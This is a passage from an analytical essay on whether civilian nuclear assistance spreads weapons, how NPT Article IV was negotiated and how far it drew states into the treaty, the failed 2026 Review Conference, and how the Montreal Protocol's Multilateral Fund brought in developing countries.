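In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether civilian help generally spreads weapons, using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that most people regard as innocuous, such as training nuclear scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that all nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

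If that is right, it counts against any bargain that offers technology in return for restraint. But an association of this kind could arise even if the assistance had no effect. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want a bomb, and that half of those 10 will start a weapons programme whether or not they get help. Eight of the 10 seek civilian help because it might be useful later, and 32 of the other 90 also seek it. Among the 40 countries that get help, four start a weapons programme, or 10 per cent. Among the 60 that do not, only one does, or under 2 per cent. Recipients start programmes at six times the rate of the other countries, although the help has not changed what any country does.

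Researchers call this a selection problem, and there is good evidence of it in the nuclear case. Miller reports that Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors after they had begun to pursue weapons.

Suppliers also choose whom to help. A companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), found very little support for the idea that non-proliferation norms determine who receives civilian help. Strategic interests explained it better, including a wish to strengthen allies and the enemies of one's enemies. Such countries often have a dangerous neighbour, and therefore their own reasons to want a bomb. A statistical model can account for known rivalries and alliances, but not for a government's private decision to keep open the option of building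 one.

Miller raises a different objection, that signing an agreement is not the same as receiving a reactor. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also on Miller's list of countries that pursued nuclear weapons without an energy programme. Fuhrmann can therefore count a country as assisted while Miller counts it as having no energy programme, which probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies.

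### Help with the hard steps

Kroenig counts only "sensitive" assistance, which means helping a country design or build a weapon, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. Research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges do not qualify. By this definition, 12 countries received sensitive help between 1958 and the late 1990s.

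The study follows 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and estimates how much each factor changes a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year. Sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 per cent, making it about eight times as high. The estimate is imprecise because nine countries acquired weapons in the period and only three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. The study's standard errors imply a range from about two to about 28 times.

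Kroenig deals with the selection problem in two ways. First, he pairs each country that received help with a similar country that did not, matching them on wealth, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade. In this comparison the increase was even larger, at more than 1,200 per cent. But none of these variables measures how much a government wanted a bomb.

The other comparison is more persuasive because it includes only the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, all of which presumably wanted a bomb. Among them, sensitive help raised the chance of getting one by 338 per cent, to a little over four times the chance without help. The range is again wide, from barely any increase to about 17 times. A government that wanted a bomb more than the others may also have tried harder to find a supplier.

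The case histories support the view that the help itself mattered. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant worked. Iraq, by contrast, tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and failed repeatedly. Even so, only four of the 12 recipients of sensitive help are known to have built a bomb, the fourth being North Korea, which tested its first device in 2006. Kroenig says Egypt failed because it could not get substantial help, but the study's own list includes French assistance to Egypt with reprocessing from 1980.

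Some of these suppliers wanted to strengthen the recipient militarily. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland, and France gave Israel a weapon design. Kroenig's result is strong evidence against sharing the hard steps, but it cannot show how often a programme that offers only peaceful benefits helps spread the bomb. Kroenig does not count CIRUS as sensitive assistance, so India appears in his study as a country that got the bomb without any.

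The IAEA's own aid raises a similar concern. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the agency's technical cooperation, which gives members equipment, training and expert advice. According to Miller's summary, countries that received such aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel and includes enrichment and reprocessing. Countries interested in weapons had a particular reason to ask for help with it, so the selection problem is at least as serious here as in Fuhrmann's study.

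### Power reactors

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme could make a bomb easier to build. It trains engineers, produces plutonium, gives a country an excuse to import sensitive equipment and may create a bureaucracy that wants a weapon. But Miller argues that the programme also exposes the country to foreign inspectors and spies, and makes it dependent on suppliers who can punish it.

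The main analysis, covering 1954 to 2000, tests whether countries with a power reactor working or under construction were more likely to start pursuing weapons the following year. The other comparisons below concern countries already pursuing them.

| | With an energy programme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting to pursue weapons in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Pursuers that acquired weapons | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
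| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of pursuit in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The difference in the first row appears to support the pessimists, but it is not statistically significant. It reflects only about four new weapons programmes in countries with an energy programme and 11 in countries without. After Miller controls for wealth and industrial capacity, an energy programme raises the odds of pursuing weapons by 40 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while industrial capacity raises them about sevenfold. When Miller counts only countries with a working power reactor, the raw association disappears, and those countries were slightly less likely than others to start pursuing weapons.

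Miller acknowledges that a moderate effect could easily go undetected with so few cases. The second row is also sensitive to how North Korea is classified. An international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there in the early 2000s. If that counts as an energy programme, half of the pursuers with such a programme succeeded, compared with two in seven of the others.

Power reactors could also look safer than they are because of which countries have them. Suppliers may refuse to sell reactors to the countries they trust least, and a government set on getting a bomb may avoid an energy programme because one would attract attention. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq switched to secret enrichment. In 1983 the US Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, partly because it expected Iraq to need a foreign reactor.

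The intelligence figures fit this explanation. American analysts underestimated about half of the time when a country had no energy programme, and much less often when it had one. They overestimated far more often instead, so they were no more accurate. Overestimating is safer for a supplier worried about secret weapons, although it may lead to accusations against countries that have done little wrong.

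### Fuel as leverage

A nuclear energy programme restrained a country most clearly when the programme needed regular imports. Most power reactors use ordinary water and run on enriched uranium. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for these reactors. A country that lost its suppliers would have to develop enrichment itself, which would look like a weapons programme.

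Dependence on American technology was one of several reasons Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb. It had intended to produce electricity and plutonium in the same reactors, using heavy water from the United States, but military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense, partly because the United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage countries to choose them. The fuel came with American inspections, and the plutonium from such reactors was less suitable for weapons.

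Taiwan had a nuclear weapons programme when the United States threatened to cut off its reactor fuel. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept the American demands. They expected nuclear power to supply half the island's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

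Miller calls these easy cases for the argument, because all three countries were friendly with the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing American military protection. France, also an ally, chose reactors that did not depend on foreign supplies and used them to make electricity and plutonium for weapons. The United States never sanctioned France. Leverage therefore required a country that still needed foreign supplies and a supplier willing to exploit that need.

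CIRUS gave its suppliers almost none of this leverage. India could run the reactor on its own uranium once Canada had built it and the United States had delivered the heavy water. The suppliers could threaten to end future cooperation but could not take back what India already had.

### Which assistance was dangerous

The evidence is strongest against sharing enrichment, reprocessing, weapons-grade material and weapon designs. These supply what a country seeking nuclear weapons finds hardest to make, and in Kroenig's study the effect holds even among countries that already had a weapons programme. Inspections protect less well here, because a country that has learned to build an enrichment plant can build another in secret.

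Safeguarded power reactors that run on imported enriched fuel look much safer. They may still modestly raise the risk of proliferation, but no country has clearly had a working power reactor before it began to pursue weapons. Argentina comes closest, and scholars dispute whether it ever intended to build nuclear weapons.

Training and research reactors are harder to judge. Fuhrmann found that they raised the risk, but the selection problem is worst here because small-scale help is easy to request and many countries received it. Miller's study excludes research reactors, so it does not contradict Fuhrmann here. Bangladesh, Ghana, Jamaica, Peru and many other countries have run research reactors without pursuing nuclear weapons. CIRUS was far more dangerous than a typical small reactor because it was large, ran on natural uranium and had no inspectors, and because India could build its own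 reprocessing plant.

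## Did Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty persuade states to join?

Atoms for Peace imposed few conditions on the countries it helped. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required them, if they joined, to renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors to all their peaceful nuclear work. Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy, is the part of the treaty that looks most like a benefit offered in return. Scholars disagree about whether countries joined because of it.

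### What members give up and what they get

The treaty is unequal by design. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, which rules out a "peaceful" device like India's. Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they produced themselves.

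Article IV has two paragraphs. The first protects every member's "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and consistent with Articles I and II. In the second, members "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, especially in members without nuclear weapons.

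The right in Article IV's first paragraph requires nothing of suppliers, and countries already had it before they signed. The undertaking in the second paragraph is new but vague. It specifies no supplier, quantity, price or date, and no body that could rule that a supplier had done too little. A duty to supply could have required each nuclear power to deliver a set amount of reactor fuel every year.

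The treaty also does not reserve access to nuclear technology for its members. Under Article III, members may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear state, but only if safeguards apply to the material. For more than two decades, many suppliers took this to require safeguards only on what they sold. A country outside the treaty could therefore buy a reactor and keep inspectors out of the rest of its nuclear programme, while a member with the same reactor had to open its whole programme to inspection.

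Access that outsiders can also get raises the outside option, *O*, in the participation condition as much as it raises the benefit of joining, *B*. It therefore gives a country no reason to join, and joining still carries the cost of restraint.

### How third countries enlarged the article

The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, had no article on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, according to *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a former Soviet diplomat. The superpowers added a single paragraph on it to the identical drafts they presented on 24 August 1967 to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. The paragraph affirmed the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, exchange information and contribute to further development. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018),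 which draws on declassified American documents, reports that Washington had wanted to hold back even this paragraph as a later concession, but the Soviet negotiators persuaded it not to.

Italy had already asked for much more. On 1 August its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed an agreement, linked to the treaty, under which the nuclear powers would periodically give a certain amount of fissile material to the countries that signed. This proposal came closest to a real duty to supply, but neither superpower welcomed it.

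In September Mexico proposed a more general obligation. As reported in a State Department telegram, countries able to help would have "the duty to contribute, according to their ability" to peaceful nuclear energy, especially in non-nuclear states. Jorge Castañeda, who led the Mexican delegation, argued that non-nuclear countries would be giving up experiments they would otherwise have carried out, so it was only fair that they receive the scientific benefits of those experiments from others. He was asking for compensation for the cost of restraint, *C*.

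Romania, Brazil and Nigeria also sought to strengthen the article, and Sweden and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) supported Mexico's position. The superpowers rejected the word "duty" but accepted a Nigerian proposal that they should "facilitate" peaceful development. A revised draft in January 1968 included part of Mexico's text. The text changed again that spring, when the UN General Assembly debated the treaty and the superpowers needed votes.

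| | Superpowers' draft, August 1967 | Mexico's proposal, September 1967 | Final text, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to peaceful use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What countries would exchange | Information | Scientific and technological information | Equipment, materials, and scientific and technological information |
| Commitment to exchange | Right to take part | Right to take part | Right to take part, and an undertaking to facilitate |
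| Commitment by countries able to help | None, only a right to contribute | Duty to contribute, according to ability | Must "co-operate in contributing" |
| Mention of developing areas | No | No | Yes |

The final text covers equipment and materials, which Mexico's proposal did not, but its commitment to help is weaker. Timerbaev reports that Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, nevertheless thought the "ransom" for the non-nuclear countries' agreement had got somewhat out of control.

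Article IV is also ambiguous. Its first paragraph refers to Articles I and II, which forbid the spread of nuclear weapons, but its second paragraph, which promises the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, does not. Some developing countries later argued that the exchange should therefore not depend on non-proliferation. Suppliers replied that this contradicted the treaty's purpose.

West Germany, Japan, Italy and Switzerland, which had advanced nuclear industries, worried instead that inspections would hamper those industries and expose commercial secrets. They won a clause in Article III requiring that safeguards not hamper economic or technological development. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the same inspections, so that foreign competitors would not be at a disadvantage. Timerbaev, who took part in some of the related talks,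 suspected that the commercial complaints were partly a cover for reluctance to give up the option of building nuclear weapons. If he was right, civilian help could not have fully overcome that reluctance.

The non-nuclear countries also obtained a promise in Article V that the nuclear powers would share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions and not charge for the research, but it proved worthless. The Soviet Union carried out 124 such explosions between 1965 and 1988, but Timerbaev writes that no country ever officially asked for the service. The explosions risked radioactive contamination, and nobody found a convincing practical need for them.

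### Was there a grand bargain?

Many diplomats and scholars describe the treaty as a "grand bargain". The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, identifies two exchanges in it. Non-nuclear states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy, and in return for a commitment by the nuclear powers to disarm. A country could have joined for either reason, or because it wanted its neighbours to renounce nuclear weapons too. The number of members is therefore weak evidence of how many Article IV persuaded.

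Swango (2014) examined diplomatic documents and rejected the claim that states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear energy. If they had, the negotiators should have known that they were making such a trade. Swango concluded that "no such understanding existed" and that the United States was unwilling to use nuclear fuel as leverage to make countries join. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, quotes these conclusions to challenge them.

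Burr's documents support Swango's view that there was no duty, but they suggest that American officials saw civilian nuclear help as an inducement. In April 1967 Henry Owen, who directed policy planning at the State Department, warned that non-nuclear countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". His proposed remedies included assurances about access to peaceful technology. Burr finds that the superpowers accepted Mexico's amendments, including the one on disarmament, mainly to build support for the treaty. They were willing to make promises in return for signatures as long as those promises committed them to very little.

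The treaty's early record does not suggest that Article IV's promises were very persuasive. The US Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported in *Evaluation Of U.S. Efforts To Promote Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that more than 50 countries were still outside the treaty in 1980, ten years after it took effect. The United States was offering technical assistance and other incentives to attract them, but some important holdouts objected that joining could harm their peaceful nuclear programmes, which Article IV was supposed to help.

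Their worry was reasonable if membership brought obligations without better access. O'Mahoney summarises Fuhrmann's study of suppliers as finding that treaty membership either had no effect on whether a country received civilian nuclear technology or made a cooperation agreement less likely. In 1975, for example, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. West Germany had joined the treaty only weeks before, and Brazil did not join until 1998.

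### What changed after India's test

The United States did not at first use its exports to persuade states to join. O'Mahoney reports that when President Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate in 1969, he wanted "no arm twisting" of other states. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, even secretly told Japan that they did not want it to ratify, because they wanted China to remain unsure about Japan's nuclear intentions.

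India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 changed this. Within five days Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, had announced a review of American policy on the treaty. Officials decided to press Japan and Italy to ratify the treaty, which both had signed. Canada, whose reactor had produced India's plutonium, went further and announced much stricter export rules that December.

Canada told Italy it would have to ratify the treaty to get Canadian uranium, and told South Korea the same about Canadian reactors. The United States was less direct, but led Italian and Japanese officials to believe that their continued access to nuclear fuel, technology and finance depended on ratification. South Korea and Italy ratified in 1975, and Japan in June 1976. O'Mahoney thinks the United States was more cautious because it had many more alliance interests to protect.

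To see why the condition mattered, suppose that a country would gain 5 from imported reactors and fuel and lose 1 from restraint, and that nothing else affects its decision.

| Suppliers' policy | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | 4 | 5 | No |
| Sell only to members | 4 | 0 | Yes |

A member gets the same access whether or not suppliers exclude outsiders, but the country joins only if they do. In the real cases of Italy and Japan, suppliers threatened to cut off trade that the two countries already relied on, so they were applying pressure as well as making an offer.

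O'Mahoney's evidence is good for these three countries but may not apply to many others. American officials chose Japan and Italy partly because both were already close to a decision, so the pressure may have sped up ratification more than it changed either country's decision. All three countries were American allies and had other reasons to join. Japan, for example, was also negotiating its inspection arrangements with the IAEA at the time. O'Mahoney does not regard supply as the only consideration.

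*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019), a broader study, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that after 1974 most major suppliers made nuclear assistance conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. From case studies of how governments decided, Gibbons concludes that offering nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade them to join, and that research on the dangers of assistance has overlooked this benefit. If so, conditional assistance both raised the risk of proliferation, by spreading knowledge, and lowered it, by bringing countries into the treaty. Neither Gibbons nor Fuhrmann's work on proliferation shows which effect was larger.

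The conditions also had gaps, since most suppliers did not insist on safeguards across a recipient's entire programme until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, even after suppliers tightened the rules. All three valued nuclear weapons highly, and India also refused to sign because the treaty preserved the imbalance between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

Conditional supply therefore seems to have persuaded some countries to join if they needed imports and were only moderately attached to the option of building nuclear weapons. But suppliers adopted that policy several years after the treaty was written, so this is evidence for the policy rather than for Article IV itself.

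### Whether membership restrained anyone

A bargain also has to change what countries do after joining. This is hard to measure because countries with no interest in nuclear weapons lose little by signing, so members would have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. This is the reverse of the selection problem in the Atoms for Peace studies.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each country was to make such commitments in the first place. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, although estimates based on a government's public record can't fully capture its secret intentions. The result also concerns the treaty as a whole, so it could reflect inspections or reassurance about neighbours as easily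 as access to civilian technology.

Membership of the treaty did not restrain every state. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. The IAEA reported Iraq to the UN Security Council in 1991, and North Korea in 1993, for breaking their safeguards obligations.

### How much help members received

The most regular form of help is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supports uses such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management. Voluntary contributions to a fund pay for most of it, and in the early 2020s the fund's target was roughly €90 million a year. The programme served about 150 countries and territories, so the target averaged around €600,000 each. That amount can matter to a small country's only radiotherapy centre, but a single power reactor costs billions. Pakistan receives this help without having joined the treaty.

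Suppliers were far less generous with technology that could produce weapons material. Shaker (1980) points out in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that when countries negotiated the treaty, only the five nuclear-weapon states enriched uranium, and everyone else had to buy from them. Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who had taken part in the negotiations, also observes that the treaty did not appear to rule out any area of peaceful nuclear energy. Washington said publicly that even reprocessing was compatible with peaceful use under safeguards. At the same time, Burr reports, it worked with European allies to keep enrichment centrifuge technology secret.

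After India's test, the restrictions became more overt. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, partly to set an example for other countries. A law passed the next year prohibited exports of reprocessing plants to non-nuclear states. Several governments objected at a 1977 conference in Salzburg that they would need plutonium as fuel in a time of energy crisis.

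Authority over export controls also moved outside the treaty, to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a US research institute. The group's seven founders included the United States and the Soviet Union, and were nearly all the countries able to build nuclear weapons from scratch (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). Most treaty members had accepted permanent limits in return for access, but they had no vote in the group, so others could change the terms of that access.

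Those terms also differ between members. In 1988 the United States confirmed Japan's right to reprocess plutonium. Iran has long argued that Article IV gives it the right to reprocess plutonium and enrich uranium. Six powers did not dispute this claim in their 2015 agreement with Iran, but the agreement tightly restricted both activities. Burr concludes that political judgements, such as whether a country has ever pursued nuclear weapons, partly determine what Article IV allows in practice. Such distinctions may be prudent, but they are hard to reconcile with the article's promise of a right "without discrimination".

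### The exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a recipient of nuclear exports must accept safeguards on its entire nuclear programme. The United States had pressed for the exemption, partly because it wanted closer relations with India as China grew stronger. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

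India kept its weapons and eight reactors closed to inspectors. It did not join the treaty, and could have joined only as a non-nuclear-weapon state because its first nuclear explosion came after 1967. Yet it could now buy foreign reactors and fuel, which other countries had been able to do only by accepting safeguards on all their nuclear facilities.

Supporters of the exemption could argue that refusing to trade with India for three decades had not disarmed it, and that inspections of 14 reactors were better than inspections of fewer. The exemption also showed members, however, that a large enough country could stay out, build the bomb and still eventually get access to civilian nuclear technology. No member left the treaty in response, so any damage to it was gradual or small. But a government considering a similar bargain would have reason to expect more from staying out, particularly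 if one of the great powers wanted it as a partner.

The exemption also led to further demands. India then sought full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and American support for its bid has made it harder for the group's governments to agree, according to The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*. Pakistan wants to join too.

### North Korea's withdrawal

Article X lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It does not require the country to return or shut down anything it acquired as a member. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes a 1968 warning from a State Department analyst that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a weapon.

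North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union made the sale of power reactors conditional on membership. The offer persuaded North Korea to join but achieved little else. The treaty allowed 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, and North Korea took more than six years. The Soviet Union collapsed without building the reactors.

In March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The following year the United States promised it two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil if it froze its plutonium programme. The deal broke down in 2002, before either reactor was finished, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In January 2003 North Korea again announced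 its withdrawal, claiming that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

North Korea made the plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so civilian help under Article IV did not produce the weapon. But the case shows how little influence suppliers have over a member that has received almost nothing and can already make its own weapons material. Each side could also point to something the other had failed to deliver.

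### The Iran war and the 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty every five years. Japan and other non-nuclear countries had wanted these reviews to check whether the nuclear powers were keeping their promises. The eleventh Review Conference met in New York in April and May 2026, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had.

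The immediate dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected that language and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to submit the draft for adoption.

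Both sides could find support in the treaty. The United States said that Iran had denied inspectors access and enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The IAEA's board had also found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. On this view, a country has the right to peaceful use under Article IV only if it obeys the rules on inspection and weapons. Iran and some other states emphasised that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked facilities under international safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons.

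Article IV does not settle the argument, because it neither mentions enrichment nor limits it, and it does not specify who decides when a country has forfeited its right. The treaty also contains no specific promise that inspected facilities will be safe from attack. The war may therefore make inspections less attractive to some governments, since inspections reveal where facilities are without protecting them. Other governments may conclude that enriching uranium close to weapons grade is too dangerous. Either conclusion would make a right to enrich less valuable than it seemed in 1968.

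The Iran war was probably not the treaty's only problem. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the war the primary cause of the failure but suggests that something else might have prevented agreement anyway. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a last attempt to agree on improvements to the review process. Many non-nuclear countries were unhappy that the nuclear powers had weakened the draft's commitments on disarmament.

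None of the three failed conferences broke down mainly over a shortage of civilian nuclear help. The 2015 dispute was about a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 dispute was about Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, lists peaceful use alongside disarmament and non-proliferation as an area where divisions remained in November. The treaty stays in force for its 191 members, who will hold their next review in 2031.

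## How did the Montreal Protocol bring developing countries in?

Since 1991, richer members of the Montreal Protocol have financed a budget to help developing countries protect the ozone layer. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, promised help with nuclear energy but set no amount. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol, including China and India, which at first stayed out.

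### Two small users that expected to grow

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable and non-toxic, and by the 1980s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics. Because they are stable, they last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where they break down and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, do similar damage. A given amount of any of these chemicals does the same harm whichever country releases it.

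Rich countries made and used most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1986 the United States, the European Community and Japan together consumed about 842,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. China consumed 46,600 tonnes and India 2,390, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

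The 1987 treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. That would achieve little if China and India, with nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, bought refrigerators and air conditioners that ran on CFCs. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites a forecast that the two countries would consume a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. Both could make the chemicals themselves, and both were reluctant to limit their growth to solve a problem that others had caused. Before members met in London in 1990, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only developing countries in the treaty that were major users of CFCs.

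### Ten extra years

The treaty's first concession to developing countries was a ten-year delay in the original deadlines for those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. At its 1990 population, China could consume up to roughly 340,000 tonnes a year, about seven times what it had used in 1986. India could consume up to about 260,000 tonnes, more than 100 times its 1986 consumption. The ceiling hardly constrained either country, so they had to give up almost nothing during the delay.

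China and India both used the freedom to increase their consumption. Between 1986 and 1994, China's nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled, while the European Union's fell by 88 per cent.

The staggered deadlines also helped smugglers. Some countries could still legally make CFCs after the industrial countries had to stop, and a high American tax made legal supplies expensive. In the mid-1990s, the industry estimated that up to a fifth of the CFCs in use had come from the black market. DeSombre expected this trade to fade as old car air conditioners wore out, and argued that the treaty would have been politically impossible without the later deadlines.

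### Closing the market to outsiders

The treaty also restricted trade between members and non-members, unless a non-member could show that it was obeying the limits anyway.

| Goods | Rule on trade with non-members |
|---|---|
| CFCs and halons | Imports banned from 1990, all exports from 1993 |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners | Members adopted a list in force from May 1992 and had a year to ban imports |
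| Products made with them but not containing them, such as some electronics | Members considered a ban but rejected it in 1993, because inspectors could rarely detect the chemicals |

From 1993, a member's exports to non-members also counted towards its own consumption limit, which gave exporters a reason to urge their customers to join.

These rules lowered the outside option (*O*) for any country that had to import the chemicals or wanted to export goods containing them. The rules also became stronger as the treaty grew, because each new member shrank the market outside it. Nuclear suppliers had sold to outsiders on easier terms than to members for decades, but the Montreal Protocol denied outsiders that advantage from the start.

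But a trade ban does little to a country that can supply itself. DeSombre points out that if China and India had stayed out, they might have formed a rival trading bloc and supplied other countries. The bans could then have discouraged countries from joining instead of encouraging them.

### What the Fund pays for

China and India made clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help. At the London meeting, members created what became the Multilateral Fund and set its first budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

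The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs a country bears by complying with the treaty. Suppose a factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year to make refrigerators. The figures below are invented, but they follow the Fund's method.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment for insulating foam and refrigerant | $420,000 |
| Licence for the replacement technology | $30,000 |
| Training, trials and fire safety | $50,000 |
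| Extra cost of the replacement chemicals in the first year, at $2 a kilogram | $100,000 |
| Savings on electricity and maintenance in the first year | −$40,000 |
| Improvements the owner would have paid for anyway | −$110,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$450,000** |

If a foreign company owned a fifth of the factory, the Fund would pay only the local share, $360,000, or $7.20 for each kilogram of annual CFC use that the project ends. Real projects cost about the same. In 1997 the World Bank, one of four agencies that carry out the Fund's work, had projects that would end the use of over 50,000 tonnes for $250 million, or about $5 a kilogram. The UN Development Programme's projects averaged nearly $8.

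Licence fees can be harder to predict than the price of machinery, because companies hold patents on many of the newer replacements. Seidel and Ye (2015), in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund*, recommend that the Fund's budgets continue to allow for these fees. Developing countries had wanted the technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but the treaty provides only for "fair and most favourable conditions".

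A factory paid exactly its incremental cost is no better off than before. In the participation condition, the payment only cancels the cost of restraint (*C*), so a country with much to gain from staying out would still refuse to join. The trade bans helped by reducing that gain.

Paying countries for their costs is also much cheaper than paying them whatever a buyer will offer. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, rich countries could buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Many of the credits came from factories that destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a waste product of making refrigerants. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cites an estimate that eliminating the gas would have cost less than €100 million, about €4.6 billion less than the price of the credits. A factory could earn almost twice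 as much from credits as from the refrigerant, so it had a reason to make more refrigerant just to have more HFC-23 to destroy.

The Fund had a milder version of this problem. A country that expected others to pay for closing its plants had little reason not to build them. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others, which the rules allowed. The Fund's governing committee then required countries to show that a project would reduce their total consumption of the chemical. It had already stopped paying to convert or close plants built after August 1995. China still made about 90 per cent of the world's halons by 1999, and DeSombre worried that such growth would let large producers demand more money to stop.

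### How much countries have paid

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the Fund has granted a total of $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. The average grant was therefore about $425,000 per project.

| Period | Agreed budget |
|---|---|
| 1991–93 | $160 million, plus $80 million for China and India |
| 1994–96 | $510 million |
| 1997–99 | $540 million |
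| 2024–26 | Just under $1 billion |
| 2027–29 | $695 million |

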